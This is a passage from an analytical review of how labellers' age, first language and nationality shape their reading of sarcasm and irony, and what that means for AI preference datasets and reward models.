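| Arabic | 68 | 14.5% | 15.7% | – | – |
| Dutch | 25 | −2.1% | −0.4% | – | – |
| English | 74 | 16.9% | 12.4% | 4.1% | 5 |
| French | 50 | 12.2% | 13.7% | 19.5% | 2 |
| German | 70 | 12.1% | 13.5% | 3.7% | 3 |
| Hindi | 24 | 1.0% | 15.4% | – | – |
| Italian | 24 | 14.1% | 3.8% | – | – |
| Portuguese | 49 | 15.3% | 7.7% | 13.9% | 2 |
| Spanish | 122 | 12.3% | 7.0% | 4.0% | 5 |

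Casola and colleagues conclude that age and student status divide labellers most, because the excess of disagreement over chance is above 10% in most languages. It is above 10% in seven of the nine languages when labellers are grouped by generation, and in five when they are grouped by gender.

In English, nationality seems to matter much less than generation, but the index is poorly suited to comparing them. When a country has only one labeller on an exchange, that person counts as a group in full agreement. This adds the same amount to the real index and the random one, which pulls the percentage excess towards zero. If English exchanges went to labellers at random, about two in five labels would come from the only person of that nationality on the exchange, compared with about one in five for generation and one in sixteen for gender. Frenda and colleagues also designed their software to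 balance nationalities when it assigned exchanges, which would make lone labellers even more common.

This may help explain why French and Portuguese differ so much from the other languages. Labellers for French came only from France and Canada, and those for Portuguese only from Portugal and Brazil, so lone labellers were rarer. The three languages with more nationalities all have an excess of about 4%. The French excess of 19.5% therefore does not mean that French and Canadian labellers differ five times as much as Indian and Irish ones.

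Ethnicity had the largest excess of any trait in English, at 21.5%. Eighteen labellers described themselves as Asian and 15 were Indian nationals, and many of these were probably the same people. Some of the ethnicity result could therefore come from a difference between Indian labellers and everyone else, which is harder to see when the index divides people into five nationalities.

Casola and colleagues also asked whether labellers read irony differently when it came from their own country. For each nationality, they took the exchanges that most of its labellers had called ironic and calculated the index for that nationality against everyone else. Indian labellers averaged 0.50 on Indian exchanges and between 0.35 and 0.39 on the others. German, Austrian and Mexican labellers also had their highest values on exchanges from their own countries. The researchers take this as a sign that cultural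 background affects sensitivity to irony in some varieties of a language.

The full results give little support to a general rule that labellers have their highest values on their own country's exchanges. Six of the 17 nationalities did, and chance alone would produce about five. Australian labellers had their lowest value on Australian exchanges. The Indian result stands out more, but Australian and British labellers also had their highest values on Indian exchanges (0.46 and 0.45), so these exchanges may have been generally divisive. The paper gives no random baseline for these figures.

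### Fifteen people, not three thousand labels

EPIC has about 3,000 labels from each country, but they come from about 15 people who each labelled 200 exchanges. Someone who needs little evidence to call a reply ironic will do so across many exchanges, so these labels are weaker evidence about a country than labels from 3,000 different people would be.

A short calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose that 15 labellers from each of two countries judge 200 exchanges each and call 30% of them ironic. If every label were independent, the 95% margin of error for the difference between the countries would be

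1.96 × √(2 × 0.3 × 0.7 / 3,000) = 2.3 percentage points

People's own rates vary, however. The three labellers of *Yor-Sarc*, who judged the same texts, used the "sarcastic" label at rates with a standard deviation of 7.6 points. With that much variation between individuals, the margin becomes

1.96 × √(2 × (0.076² / 15 + 0.3 × 0.7 / 3,000)) = 5.9 percentage points

Giving each labeller an unlimited number of exchanges would reduce it only to 5.4 points, while spreading the same 3,000 labels over 60 people per country would reduce it to 3.6.

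The actual differences between countries are about this size. Australian labellers called 33% of EPIC exchanges ironic by majority and American labellers 26%, according to counts in *Does Anyone see the Irony here?* (Frenda, Lo and colleagues, 2023) that leave out ties and exchanges reserved for testing. This 7-point gap, the widest of the ten between pairs of countries, is far outside the 2.3-point margin but only just outside the 5.9-point one. Three people are also too few to estimate the standard deviation reliably. If it were 12 points among EPIC's labellers, the margin would be 8.9 points, which is more than the gap.

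The problem is worst for the baby boomers, because there were only three of them. They called 36% of exchanges ironic, compared with 23% for Generation X (aged 42 to 57), but a single labeller could account for that gap. If two of the three had matched the Generation X rate and the third had called 60% of exchanges ironic, the group's figure would be about the same.

MultiPICo's random baseline does not solve this, because it draws new groups for every exchange. It gives a reasonable average, but it does not show how far a random grouping of the same 74 people, kept fixed across exchanges, could differ from that average. *GRASP* (Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues, 2023) describes a test that does. The test keeps each person's labels together and shuffles the demographic profiles among the people, so one labeller's whole set of judgements might move from "Irish, aged 30" to "Indian, aged 50".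 Repeating the shuffle many times shows how often randomly assigned profiles produce a difference as large as the real one. Casola and colleagues report no such test.

Tracking individual labellers across items can change how many labellers a study needs. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) compares statistical tests that do this with tests that do not. The tests that tracked labellers gave higher p-values. For one dataset of safety ratings of chatbot conversations, the best number of labellers per item rose from 40 to 100.

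Still, there is a reason to think MultiPICo's results are not all accidents of recruitment. No labeller worked in more than one language, so each of the nine languages had a separate group of labellers. The excess for generation was positive in eight of the nine, as was the excess for gender. If positive and negative results were equally likely, eight or more positives out of nine would occur about 2% of the time for each trait. But across all six traits that Casola and colleagues examined, including employment status, 45 of the 48 results were positive. Either almost every trait matters a little or something in the calculation raises all the results.

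### Comparing totals instead of individual texts

A later analysis of the same English labels found no significant differences between groups. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* took a random sample of 1,000 labels from the English part of MultiPICo and compared how often each group chose "ironic". The share ranged from 29% to 36% across age groups (p = 0.25), from 30% to 34% across genders (p = 0.27) and from 28% to 37% across nationalities (p = 0.41).

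This is consistent with the polarisation results, because groups with equal totals can still disagree about individual replies. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos, 2026) shows with simulated comments that pooling labels can hide a difference between groups in this way. In two real datasets of toxic and hateful comments, with about five labels per comment, the paper also found that labellers were split on some comments in a way that no grouping could explain. It estimates that reliably attributing disagreement to groups takes up to 20 labellers per comment, about four times as many as MultiPICo has.

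The same analysis found a difference by age in the Conversational Sarcasm Corpus, where the share of replies rated sarcastic ranged from 26% to 36% across three age groups (p = 0.048). Clustering is a much smaller problem here because, with 872 observers, a sample of 1,000 ratings contains little more than one per person on average. But this was the only significant result among seven tests on irony and sarcasm, and seven tests would produce at least one p-value below 0.05 by chance about 30% of the time. The full corpus has 31,984 ratings, so a larger test would be easy to run.

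### Six Italian linguists and three kinds of English

Labellers also differed by generation in a small Italian study balanced for age and gender. Balestrucci, Oliverio and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Perspectivist Understanding of Irony through Rhetorical Figures*, recruited three women and three men with training in linguistics, two from each of Generations X, Y and Z. All six labelled the same 200 Italian exchanges from MultiPICo. A majority of the original labellers had already judged each reply ironic, so the six labelled how the irony worked, for instance through exaggeration, analogy or a rhetorical question.

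With labellers grouped by generation, the polarisation index was 31% above the random baseline (0.191 against 0.146), while grouping them by gender put it 6% below. In one exchange, a post says that a football team is about to face its first strong opponent, and the reply asks, "Which one of the two?" All four younger linguists labelled the reply only as a rhetorical question. Both members of Generation X labelled it as a sudden change of topic, although one also marked it as a rhetorical question.

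Everyone labelled everything, so no group is missing from these percentages, but they depend on six people. Six people can be divided into three pairs in 15 ways, so even if pairing by generation gave the highest index, a meaningless pairing would do so one time in 15, or about 7%. Two linguists of the same age might also have learned the same definitions at university. Agreement was low, with an average kappa of 0.20, and the study provides no direct evidence on whether generations differ in noticing irony.

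In *BESSTIE*, Srirag, Joshi and colleagues (2025) collected sarcasm labels for Australian, Indian and British English. One first-language speaker from each country labelled reviews and Reddit comments from that country only, so differences between the labellers cannot be separated from differences between the texts. The labellers called 42% of the Australian Reddit comments sarcastic, 22% of the British ones and 13% of the Indian ones. Australians on Reddit may be more sarcastic, or the Australian labeller may have had a lower threshold for calling a comment sarcastic.

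The study is more useful for showing how much two people from the same country disagree. A second labeller for each variety of English judged 50 of the texts, and the kappas for sarcasm between the two labellers were 0.47 for Australian English, 0.51 for Indian and 0.63 for British. In the 2016 study, the Indian linguists had kappas of 0.51 and 0.52 with the American labels on tweets. On these figures, two Australians agreed about sarcasm no better than an Indian and an American did, though 50 texts is a small sample and kappas from different texts are only roughly comparable.

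## What age, first language and country stand for

Companies can easily record a labeller's age, first language and country, but each can stand for several causes. A 60-year-old may read a message differently from a 25-year-old because ageing has affected how they understand language, because their generation uses sarcasm differently, or because they spend less time online. These causes call for different remedies, since a company can explain an emoji to its labellers in one sentence but cannot undo the effects of ageing.

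Most of the evidence on causes comes from psychology experiments. Psychologists usually write the texts themselves and decide what the speaker means, so they know which readers interpret it correctly. But their invented stories are much tidier than real tweets.

### Older readers take sarcasm literally

*Older adults have difficulty in decoding sarcasm* (Phillips, Allen and colleagues, 2015) tested 116 adults in Scotland: 40 aged 18 to 39, 40 aged 40 to 64, and 36 aged 65 to 86. Participants watched 15 short videos, ten of them sarcastic, and read 20 stories, half of which ended in a sarcastic remark. The oldest group understood the sarcastic videos and stories less well than the two younger groups, but did as well on the sincere ones. Across all the stories, the oldest group answered 90.6% of questions correctly, compared with 94.5% for the youngest group and 95.5% for the middle-aged group.

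The gap might be smaller for labellers, who normally have the whole message in front of them. Participants saw the stories one sentence at a time and could not go back. When Phillips and colleagues tried showing the whole story with the questions below it, young and old participants both gave nearly perfect answers.

The experiment gives only limited support to the idea that cognitive decline explains the oldest group's difficulty with sarcasm. That group did worse on a test of working memory, but this did not account for the difficulty. They were also worse at recognising emotions in faces, which explained part of the difference on the videos but none of it on the stories.

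Another possibility is that older people prefer to see the positive side of things. Sarcasm usually words criticism as praise, so someone with this preference might take the praise literally. Pomareda, Simkute and Phillips tested this idea in *Age-related differences in the ability to decode intentions from non-literal language*. They used ironic compliments, such as telling a good sportsman, "I bet you were rubbish at it," which should be easy for a reader who prefers the positive meaning. Forty people aged 18 to 25 and 38 aged 65 to 79 read eight stories with sarcastic criticisms and eight with ironic compliments. The older group understood an average of 6.00 sarcastic criticisms, against 7.10 for the younger group, a difference of 0.63 standard deviations. The gap was larger for ironic compliments, where the older group averaged 1.79 and the younger group 5.03, a difference of 1.39 standard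 deviations.

Guessing would have given a score of about 4, since the questions had yes-or-no answers. The older readers consistently took friendly teasing as an insult, the opposite of a positive bias. They remembered the facts of the stories as well as the younger group did. Pomareda and colleagues suggest that ironic compliments are harder because people rarely come across them, which would make familiarity part of the explanation.

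### Winks and smiles

Emoji are a good way to study familiarity because their meanings are recent and vary between groups. In *The Role of Emoticons in Sarcasm Comprehension in Younger and Older Adults*, Howman and Filik (2020) gave 28 people in their twenties and 28 aged 65 to 76 online conversations containing ambiguous praise, such as "But you're so quick though". The younger group took the praise as sarcastic 11.2% of the time when it ended in a full stop and 21.9% when it ended in a typed wink. The older group did so 7.7% of the time with either ending.

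People who used the wink more in their own messages were more likely to read sarcasm into comments that had one (correlation 0.40). Howman and Filik calculated this correlation over both age groups together. The younger group used the wink more and also saw more sarcasm, so the correlation could come from familiarity with the wink or from any other difference between the groups.

Garcia, Țurcan and colleagues later tested the wink emoji instead of the typed version in *Emoji as a Tool to Aid the Comprehension of Written Sarcasm*. They compared 48 people aged 18 to 28 with 48 aged 65 to 81, using stories in which the facts showed what the sender meant. In one story, Sky notices that Erin looks scruffy at a party and texts, "I see you made an effort". Readers rated how Erin would take the message, from 1 (literal) to 8 (sarcastic).

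| Message | Younger, no emoji | Older, no emoji | Younger, wink | Older, wink |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcastic criticism | 5.89 | 4.47 | 6.37 | 6.38 |
| Sarcastic praise | 5.41 | 4.24 | 6.57 | 6.13 |
| Sincere criticism | 2.00 | 1.57 | 3.01 | 3.39 |
| Sincere praise | 2.21 | 1.41 | 3.07 | 3.12 |

The wink closed the age gap on sarcastic messages, so these older readers could understand sarcasm when the sender marked it. The wink also made sincere messages seem more sarcastic, and this increase was almost twice as large among older readers as among younger ones.

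Garcia and colleagues also asked directly whether Erin would think Sky was being sarcastic. For sincere criticism with a wink, both age groups averaged 4.52 on this question, well above their ratings for the meaning. Some readers apparently called a message sarcastic even though they had understood it correctly. So a labeller who labels a sincere message sarcastic in a dataset may still have understood what the writer meant.

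The clearest evidence for convention comes from China, where many young people use the smiling emoji sarcastically on the messaging app WeChat. *Respecting the Old and Loving the Young* (Cui, 2022) compared Mandarin speakers aged 18 to 30 with those aged 40 to 59 in two experiments, with 175 and 344 participants. Participants read ambiguous praise, for example of someone's choice of camping site, followed by the smile. In the first experiment, when the sender was a young close friend, younger readers rated the message's friendliness 3.59 out of 7 and older readers rated it 5.67.

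Younger readers also took the sender's age into account. In the second experiment, their odds of seeing sarcasm were about 38 times higher for a young sender than for an old one when the two people were close, and 14 times higher when they were not. The sender's age made no difference to older readers.

Cui suggests that the older readers may have had a positive bias, but Pomareda and colleagues' results count against that. General cognitive decline is also an unlikely explanation, because most of Cui's older group would have been in Phillips and colleagues' middle-aged group, which had no trouble with sarcasm. That comparison is not conclusive, because the two studies used different languages and tasks. Still, the simplest explanation is that the over-40s had not learned a convention that younger people use mainly with each other.

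Generations may also differ in what they call ironic. *Socio-cultural and individual factors in verbal irony use and understanding* (Banasik-Jemielniak and Kałowski, 2022) reviews an experiment by Simpson on ironic situations. Younger people's irony ratings for five of the stories were on average 5.1% higher than those of people born before 1996. Simpson suggests that the meaning of "ironic" may be loosening. If the same is true of "sarcastic", labellers of different ages could understand a message the same way but label it differently.

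### How older readers can both miss sarcasm and see too much

The laboratory results seem to conflict with Oprea and Magdy's Twitter experiment, in which UK women over 45 caught as much sarcasm as younger women but mistook about twice as many non-sarcastic tweets for sarcasm. Converting Pomareda and colleagues' scores to d′ (ability) and c (threshold), the measures used for the tweet results, shows where they conflict.

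| Remark | Readers | Sarcasm or irony caught | False alarms | d′ (derived) | c (derived) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive words ("great") | Younger | 89% | 14% | 2.28 | −0.08 |
| Positive words ("great") | Older | 75% | 15% | 1.72 | 0.19 |
| Negative words ("rubbish") | Younger | 63% | 8% | 1.75 | 0.55 |
| Negative words ("rubbish") | Older | 22% | 1% | 1.48 | 1.50 |

The older readers had a lower d′ for both kinds of remark, as the older women did on the UK women's tweets. Older readers needed more evidence than younger ones before seeing sarcasm in the stories, but less in the tweets. These are rough figures calculated from group averages, but they suggest that older readers were less able to tell sarcastic remarks from literal ones in both experiments, and that the results differ only in which way older readers lean when they are unsure.

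The wording of the question might have caused this. Pomareda and colleagues asked what the speaker believed, while Oprea and Magdy asked for a sarcasm label, which may have prompted people to look for sarcasm. But when Garcia and colleagues asked directly about sarcasm, older readers still gave sarcastic messages without an emoji lower ratings than younger readers did.

Missing facts are a better explanation. The stories say that Erin looks scruffy or that John is good at sport, so the reader only has to combine the remark with what came before. A tweet on its own often leaves out such facts, so the reader has to rely on its style. Someone who does not know how younger people write might mistake ordinary exaggeration or enthusiasm for mockery. Garcia and colleagues found that one cue can overcome older readers' preference for a literal meaning, but the cue only brought them level with younger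 readers, so it would not by itself double their false alarms.

The laboratory studies found difficulties in people over 65, and Phillips and colleagues found no decline before that age, but the Twitter groups began at 45. Unless most of the Twitter labellers were much older than 45, unfamiliar style is a more likely cause of their false alarms than cognitive ageing. None of these researchers tested this directly by giving the same people both tasks.

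### Learning English and living among its speakers

A labeller whose first language is not English may misjudge sarcasm because they have limited English vocabulary and grammar, find it hard to infer unstated meaning in English, or have spent little time with people who use English sarcastically. If the third explanation is right, people who move to an English-speaking country should get better at judging sarcasm.

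*Online Sarcasm and its Perception by Second Language Learners* (Al-Fatlawi, 2018) compared 30 British readers with two groups of 30 Iraqi learners of English. One group was studying in Iraq and had never visited an English-speaking country. The other had taken degrees in Iraq and then spent one to four years at British universities. All three groups read 30 texts from a Manchester United forum and two parenting forums, rated how sarcastic each text was on a seven-point scale, and highlighted the sarcastic parts.

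Both groups of learners differed significantly from the British readers. Neither time in Britain nor proficiency in English had a detectable effect, which counts against two of the three explanations. However, with 30 people in each group, Al-Fatlawi's experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.7 standard deviations and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one, so it could have missed a moderate benefit from a few years abroad. The two groups of learners were also different people, so the results do not show whether anyone improved after moving.

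The learners' highlights show that they relied more than British readers on visible signs such as exaggeration, capital letters and exclamation marks. Al-Fatlawi analysed 142 forum threads and found that such signs played only a minor role in sarcasm, and that insincerity was its most basic feature. A reader who depends on visible signs will miss deadpan sarcasm and suspect sarcasm in emphatic but sincere messages. This could explain the extra false alarms that Oprea and Magdy found among labellers whose first language was not English. Al-Fatlawi's texts all came from threads that contained sarcasm, so they are a poor test of how often learners raise false alarms.

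Second-language readers can understand sarcasm well when a text supplies the facts. In Pomareda and colleagues' experiment, 60% of the younger group were not native speakers of English, though all were students at Scottish universities. The paper does not give their scores separately, but the younger group as a whole understood an average of 7.10 of the eight sarcastic criticisms. Even if all 16 native speakers had understood all eight, the other 24 must have averaged at least 6.5. That is higher than the average of 6.00 in the older group, nearly all of whom were native speakers.

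Al-Fatlawi's learners also had surrounding text to help them, but that text came from British football fans and parents. The learners may have lacked knowledge of British life as well as skill in English. Because every learner was Iraqi and every comparison reader was British, the study cannot separate the effect of first language from the effect of country.

### How often a country uses sarcasm

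Surveys that cover several countries usually ask how often people are sarcastic rather than test how well they recognise sarcasm. In *Who Uses Sarcasm and Why?*, Sheik Dawood, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,231 adults in five countries, using the Sarcasm Self-Report Scale, which asks how likely people are to be sarcastic in various situations, and a second scale about their reasons. Age and sex predicted how much sarcasm people used, and cultural values helped to explain how and why they used it, but neither scale tests whether people can recognise sarcasm in others.

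Banasik-Jemielniak and Kałowski describe an earlier survey in which Blasko and colleagues questioned 836 people in China, the United States and Mexico. Americans and Mexicans reported using more sarcasm than Chinese participants, but people in all three countries gave very similar reasons for using it. Blasko and colleagues suggest that sarcasm towards a superior may look like defiance in China, where people place more weight on hierarchy. A person who avoids sarcasm for that reason could still recognise it.

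Howman and Filik measured both use and interpretation of sarcasm, and found a weak link between them. People who reported using more sarcasm were somewhat more likely to see it in comments with a wink (correlation 0.26), but hardly more likely to see it in comments without one (0.08). The comments were deliberately ambiguous, so seeing more sarcasm in them shows a lower threshold for judging a comment sarcastic, not greater skill at detecting sarcasm. In Jang, Braun and Frassinelli's experiment, frequent users of sarcasm seemed, if anything, to have a higher threshold. It is therefore unclear whether labellers from a country where sarcasm is common would apply the label more or less often.

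National averages also hide differences within countries. In a study by Dress and colleagues that Banasik-Jemielniak and Kałowski review, people from the northern United States described themselves as more sarcastic than southerners did, and were far more likely to define sarcasm as humorous. The reviewers warn against using national culture scores to predict what one person will do. Answers that correlate strongly across national averages may be almost uncorrelated, or even correlated in the opposite direction, across individuals.

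### What training and context could fix

Each explanation predicts a different pattern of mistakes and a different remedy. The predictions below are inferences from the experiments, none of which tested a training course for labellers.

| Possible cause | Expected pattern | Would training help? | Would context help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive ageing | Takes sarcasm literally | Probably not much | Yes, if the text stays in view or the writer marks the sarcasm |
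| Unfamiliar online conventions | Errors in both directions on emoji and informal style | Yes, if it teaches the conventions | Only if the facts make the meaning clear |
| A different idea of what "sarcastic" means | Understands the message but labels it differently | Yes, a definition may be enough | No |
| Limited proficiency | Misreads difficult wording, sincere or sarcastic | Only through long study of the language | Partly |
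| Reliance on visible signs | Misses deadpan remarks and suspects emphatic ones | Perhaps, through practice with feedback | Yes, if it supplies the missing facts |
| Unfamiliar local references | Errors on local topics only | No, unless it covers those topics | Yes, often with one line of explanation |
| A different expectation of how common sarcasm is | Too many or too few "sarcastic" labels on every topic | Yes, through instructions and examples | Not much |

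Oprea and Magdy's results only partly fit this scheme. Context helped labellers with another first language catch more sarcasm but did not reduce their false alarms, so a lack of facts was probably not their only difficulty.

### A labeller from Lagos who lives in London

A woman who grew up in Lagos with English as her first language and now lives in London would count as British in a project that recruits by residence, but might count as Nigerian in one that recruits by nationality. Both projects would accept her as a first-language speaker. None of the studies above included a group like hers, so how she would read sarcasm can only be predicted.

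Suppose a user writes to a chatbot, "Well done, you have been on this since morning." In Nigerian English, "well done" is a common and friendly greeting to someone who is working. A reader in London may well take the same words as a complaint that the chatbot is slow. The explanations then make different predictions:

- If the variety of English she grew up with matters most, she will take the message as sincere.
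- If time among local speakers matters most, she will read it as other Londoners do, and probably see a complaint.
- If first language matters only because it reflects proficiency, she should have no particular difficulty, but this does not indicate which meaning she will choose.
- If she considers it rude to mock someone who is helping, she may lean towards a sincere reading here and also in messages with no Nigerian wording.

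She may also know both uses and see that the message is ambiguous. A general course on spotting sarcasm would then do little for her, and could make her judgements worse by teaching her that praise for slow work is always a complaint. Telling her where the user comes from would help much more. A labeller who had lived only in London would need that information too, along with an explanation of the Nigerian greeting.

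Her experience would not help her judge a joke about Manchester United if she does not follow football, or a smile emoji on WeChat. For those messages, knowing whether she had met the reference or convention before would be more useful than knowing her country and first language.

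## When reading a message as sarcastic changes the preferred response

A labeller who mistakes a Nigerian greeting for a complaint may still choose the same reply as one who reads it correctly. If one reply apologises for the delay and the other returns the greeting, the labeller who made the mistake will probably choose the apology. But if both replies carry on with the task, the mistake won't affect the choice. Whether premise 2 holds may also depend on where the sarcasm is.

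### Where labellers meet sarcasm

Sometimes the sarcasm is in the user's message. Suppose a user writes, "Nice, the menu has moved again." The chatbot could simply explain where to find the menu, or it could first joke that the menu gets restless. A labeller who reads the message as a complaint may like the joke because it shows that the chatbot understood. A labeller who thinks the user likes the new layout may find the joke pointless, or even take it as a dig at the user.

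An AI reply can also be sarcastic when the user is not. Suppose someone has locked themselves out for the third time this month and asks how to get a spare key. Two replies give the same instructions, but one begins with "Impressive consistency." A labeller might take the remark literally and find it odd, enjoy it as friendly teasing, or find the teasing rude. A rule about how to interpret users would not settle which reply is better, because the user's meaning is already clear.

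Finally, a user may ask the AI to interpret a sarcastic message. For example, a manager might paste in a colleague's message, "Sure, I'd love to stay late again. Who needs weekends?", and ask whether the colleague minds. One reply says she is happy to stay, and the other says she sounds fed up. Choosing between them has little to do with taste, because the first reply misreads the message.

That message is an example from *Sarc7* (Gao, Jeong and colleagues, 2025), a test that sorts sarcasm into seven types. *Sarc7* classes it as "brooding", meaning frustration behind a polite surface. Four labellers agreed on a type for each of 690 lines of dialogue, and a fifth person then labelled the lines independently. The fifth person's label matched the agreed one for 87% of self-deprecating lines and 95% of lines with no sarcasm, but only 39% of brooding lines. In some of those mismatches, the fifth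 person probably recognised the sarcasm but chose a different type, which would not affect the answer to the manager. Still, users are likely to complain in a tone of polite frustration, and even trained readers found it hard to identify.

### Hearing the joke and liking it

A preference label combines whether the labeller noticed the sarcasm with whether they liked it. Oprea, Wilson and Magdy (2022) measured these separately in *Should a Chatbot be Sarcastic?*. They took 250 short texts in which Twitter users described something they had done, and showed participants seven computer-written replies at a time. Participants rated each reply from 0 to 4 for sarcasm, humour, coherence and how specific it was to the text. They then chose the reply they would use and rated how appropriate it was to answer sarcastically.

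Participants had rated more than half of the replies they chose as non-sarcastic. They still tended to choose non-sarcastic replies in the 80 cases where they considered sarcasm highly appropriate. Sarcasm made a reply more popular mainly when the participant also found it funny. Participants thought sarcasm suited jokes better than other texts, and suited news about family worse.

The participants noticed the sarcasm and mostly did not want it, but they might have chosen it more often had it been better written. One program answered "I ran out of characters" with "Yay! Good job not knowing how to write." No program averaged 1 out of 4 or higher for humour. The program that was not designed to be sarcastic was the most coherent, at 2.3 out of 4, compared with 1.4 for the most sarcastic one.

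It is also unclear whose taste such ratings represent. Loakman and colleagues checked 17 papers in which people evaluated computer-written humour, irony or sarcasm. Only seven reported anything about the evaluators' backgrounds. Four gave language proficiency, four gave location or nationality, and none gave age. Oprea and colleagues recruited participants by country of residence but removed the country's name from the published information sheet. This research therefore cannot show whether age, first language or country affects how much people like a sarcastic reply.

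Other work suggests that taste does vary. In *Humor in Word Embeddings*, Gultchin, Patterson and colleagues (2019) found that demographic groups differed in which single words they found funny. Office workers surveyed for *Understanding Communication Preferences of Information Workers in Engagement with Text-Based Conversational Agents* (2024) wanted more humour from a chatbot when writing stories or playing games than in other settings. The joke's target matters too. Loakman and colleagues expect Republicans to be less amused by a joke about Donald Trump's pettiness, although they would understand it.

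Some evaluations described as preferences measure only whether people recognise the sarcasm. Gao and colleagues report that human evaluators preferred the sarcasm produced by one way of prompting a model, but the evaluators were judging whether each statement matched the requested type of sarcasm, so a rude or unfunny line could still do well.

### A formula for the effect on preferences

Let s be the chance that a labeller reads the message as sarcastic. Let a be the chance that they prefer the playful reply if they read it that way, and b the chance that they prefer it if they read the message as sincere. Then

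P(playful reply preferred) = s × a + (1 − s) × b

The following numbers are illustrative and refer to the message about the menu.

| Group | s | a | b | Prefers the playful reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 70% |
| B | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 40% |
| C | 0.8 | 0.425 | 0.3 | 40% |

Group B has the same taste as group A but reads the message as sarcastic less often. Group C reads it as sarcastic as often as group A but likes the joking reply less. Groups B and C produce identical preference rates, so nobody can tell from the labels alone whether a group missed the sarcasm or disliked the joking reply. Explaining the sarcasm would change group B's choices but not group C's, because group C already understood it.

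When two groups have the same taste, the difference between their preference rates is

(s for group A − s for group B) × (a − b)

For groups A and B this is 0.6 × 0.5, or 30 percentage points. The difference is zero when a equals b, however differently the groups read the message. That could happen if the playful reply sent the user to the wrong menu and hardly anyone chose it under either reading. The difference reverses if a is smaller than b, as it might be for labellers who think an annoyed user doesn't want jokes. So knowing that one group hears more sarcasm isn't enough to predict which reply it will favour.

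For the colleague's message, s is the chance that a labeller hears sarcasm in the pasted text, and the relevant choice is the reply that says she is fed up. Nearly everyone who hears the sarcasm should choose that reply and nearly everyone else should reject it. That would put a close to 1 and b close to 0, so almost all of the difference in how labellers read the message would appear in the labels.

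Measured differences in reading are much smaller than the invented gap of 0.6. In Oprea and Magdy's 2020 experiment, UK women over 45 labelled 23% of the younger UK women's sincere tweets sarcastic, while the matched group labelled 11% sarcastic. With a at 0.8 and b at 0.3, that difference would shift preferences by between five and six percentage points. The two groups labelled the sarcastic tweets sarcastic equally often, so the predicted shift for those tweets is zero.

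A study would need about 1,200 independent choices from each group, all on pairs where the two readings favour different replies, to have an 80% chance of detecting a shift of that size. If one pair in 100 were like that, an ordinary preference dataset would need about 120,000 choices from each group, so a real effect of sarcasm could easily go unnoticed in existing data.

### When nobody asks about sarcasm

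Most of the experiments on reading differences asked people directly about sarcasm, but preference tasks do not. The Indian linguists who grew suspicious of every sentence might have noticed less sarcasm if they had been comparing replies. In preference tasks, groups could differ less than the experiments suggest if everyone notices less sarcasm, or more if some people notice it only when told to look for it. Oprea, Wilson and Magdy's participants did choose between replies, but only after rating every reply for sarcasm.

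Labelling instructions can also weaken the link between how labellers read a message and which response they choose. A rule about how to read praise for an obvious fault would bring the groups' values of s closer together. A rule to avoid jokes unless the user asks for them would not change the readings, but it would lower both a and b and probably narrow the gap between them. Either rule could make the groups' labels more alike, although the second would also count against playful replies that users might have enjoyed.

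Researchers could test the link by telling one group of labellers that the user was being sarcastic and another that the user was sincere. These two groups' choices would give direct estimates of a and b. A third group would see the same pairs without being told either, and would be asked about sarcasm only after choosing. If the formula's prediction matched the third group's choices, that would support premise 2.

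### What disagreements in preference data are about

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examines why labellers disagree in two datasets. MultiPref has 10,000 pairs of AI replies, each judged by four labellers, and HelpSteer2 has 12,000 pairs, each judged by three to five. Preferences diverged on 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs. The researchers sorted the causes of disagreement in samples of these pairs into ten categories, and a pair could have more than one cause. Length was the most common, contributing to 38% of disagreements in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2.

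None of the ten categories of disagreement is sarcasm, humour or tone. The closest to labellers differing over whether they recognise sarcasm is an unclear request, which contributed to 20% of disagreements in MultiPref and 22% in HelpSteer2. In one case, a user told the AI to pretend to be a database server, and one reply described the server in the first person while the other started behaving like one. The closest to labellers differing over whether they like sarcasm is aesthetic taste, which contributed to 14% and 22% of disagreements and mainly concerned creative writing.

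Multiplying these shares by the disagreement rates suggests that unclear requests cause disputes on about 8% of all MultiPref pairs and 5% of HelpSteer2 pairs. Disputes over whether a user was sarcastic are presumably much rarer. But Zhang and colleagues developed their categories from 100 disagreements per dataset. If sarcasm caused one disagreement in 100, a sample of that size would have a 37% chance of containing no examples.

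Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements reflect individual preferences rather than labellers' errors. A disagreement over sarcasm can involve both. A labeller who mistakes a sarcastic complaint for praise may still choose the reply that best suits praise.

The standard reward models the researchers tested did not identify divisive pairs. The gap between a model's two scores should be small when people disagree, but these gaps separated divisive pairs from agreed ones slightly worse than chance (0.44 to 0.49, where 0.5 is chance). Reward models that the researchers trained to predict a range of scores for each reply did better, at 0.58 to 0.65. Such a model might flag a joke as divisive, but it would not show whether people had misunderstood or disliked it.

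Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, searched seven preference datasets for patterns without deciding beforehand what to look for. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that breaks the difference between two replies into a few recurring features. A language model then described each feature, and the researchers estimated how much each one changed a reply's chance of being preferred, after adjusting for length.

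One of the features was answering with a witty joke or one-liner instead of advice, which raised the chance of winning on Reddit by three percentage points. Flippant jokes also raised a reply's chances on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote between AI replies, but lowered them in HH-RLHF, an early dataset from Anthropic. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) found a similar contrast for politeness, which labellers favoured in MultiPref and in PRISM, a dataset of conversations about values and controversial topics, but apparently not in Arena data. These datasets differ in their prompts and replies as well as their labellers, so the contrasts cannot be attributed to the labellers' backgrounds.

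Movva and colleagues also looked for differences between groups in Community Alignment, a dataset that records labellers' age and country. Age significantly affected one preference, whether labellers preferred prose or lists. Country affected five, including preferences for cautious choices and environmentally friendly options. None of the six concerned jokes or sarcasm.

That is weak evidence against an effect of sarcasm. The replies in Community Alignment came from one model prompted to express different values, and they varied little in style. Labellers cannot show a preference between a joke and a plain answer if they never get that choice. The features also describe only the replies, so the method could show that jokes win more often overall, but not that they win only when a labeller takes the user's message as sarcastic.

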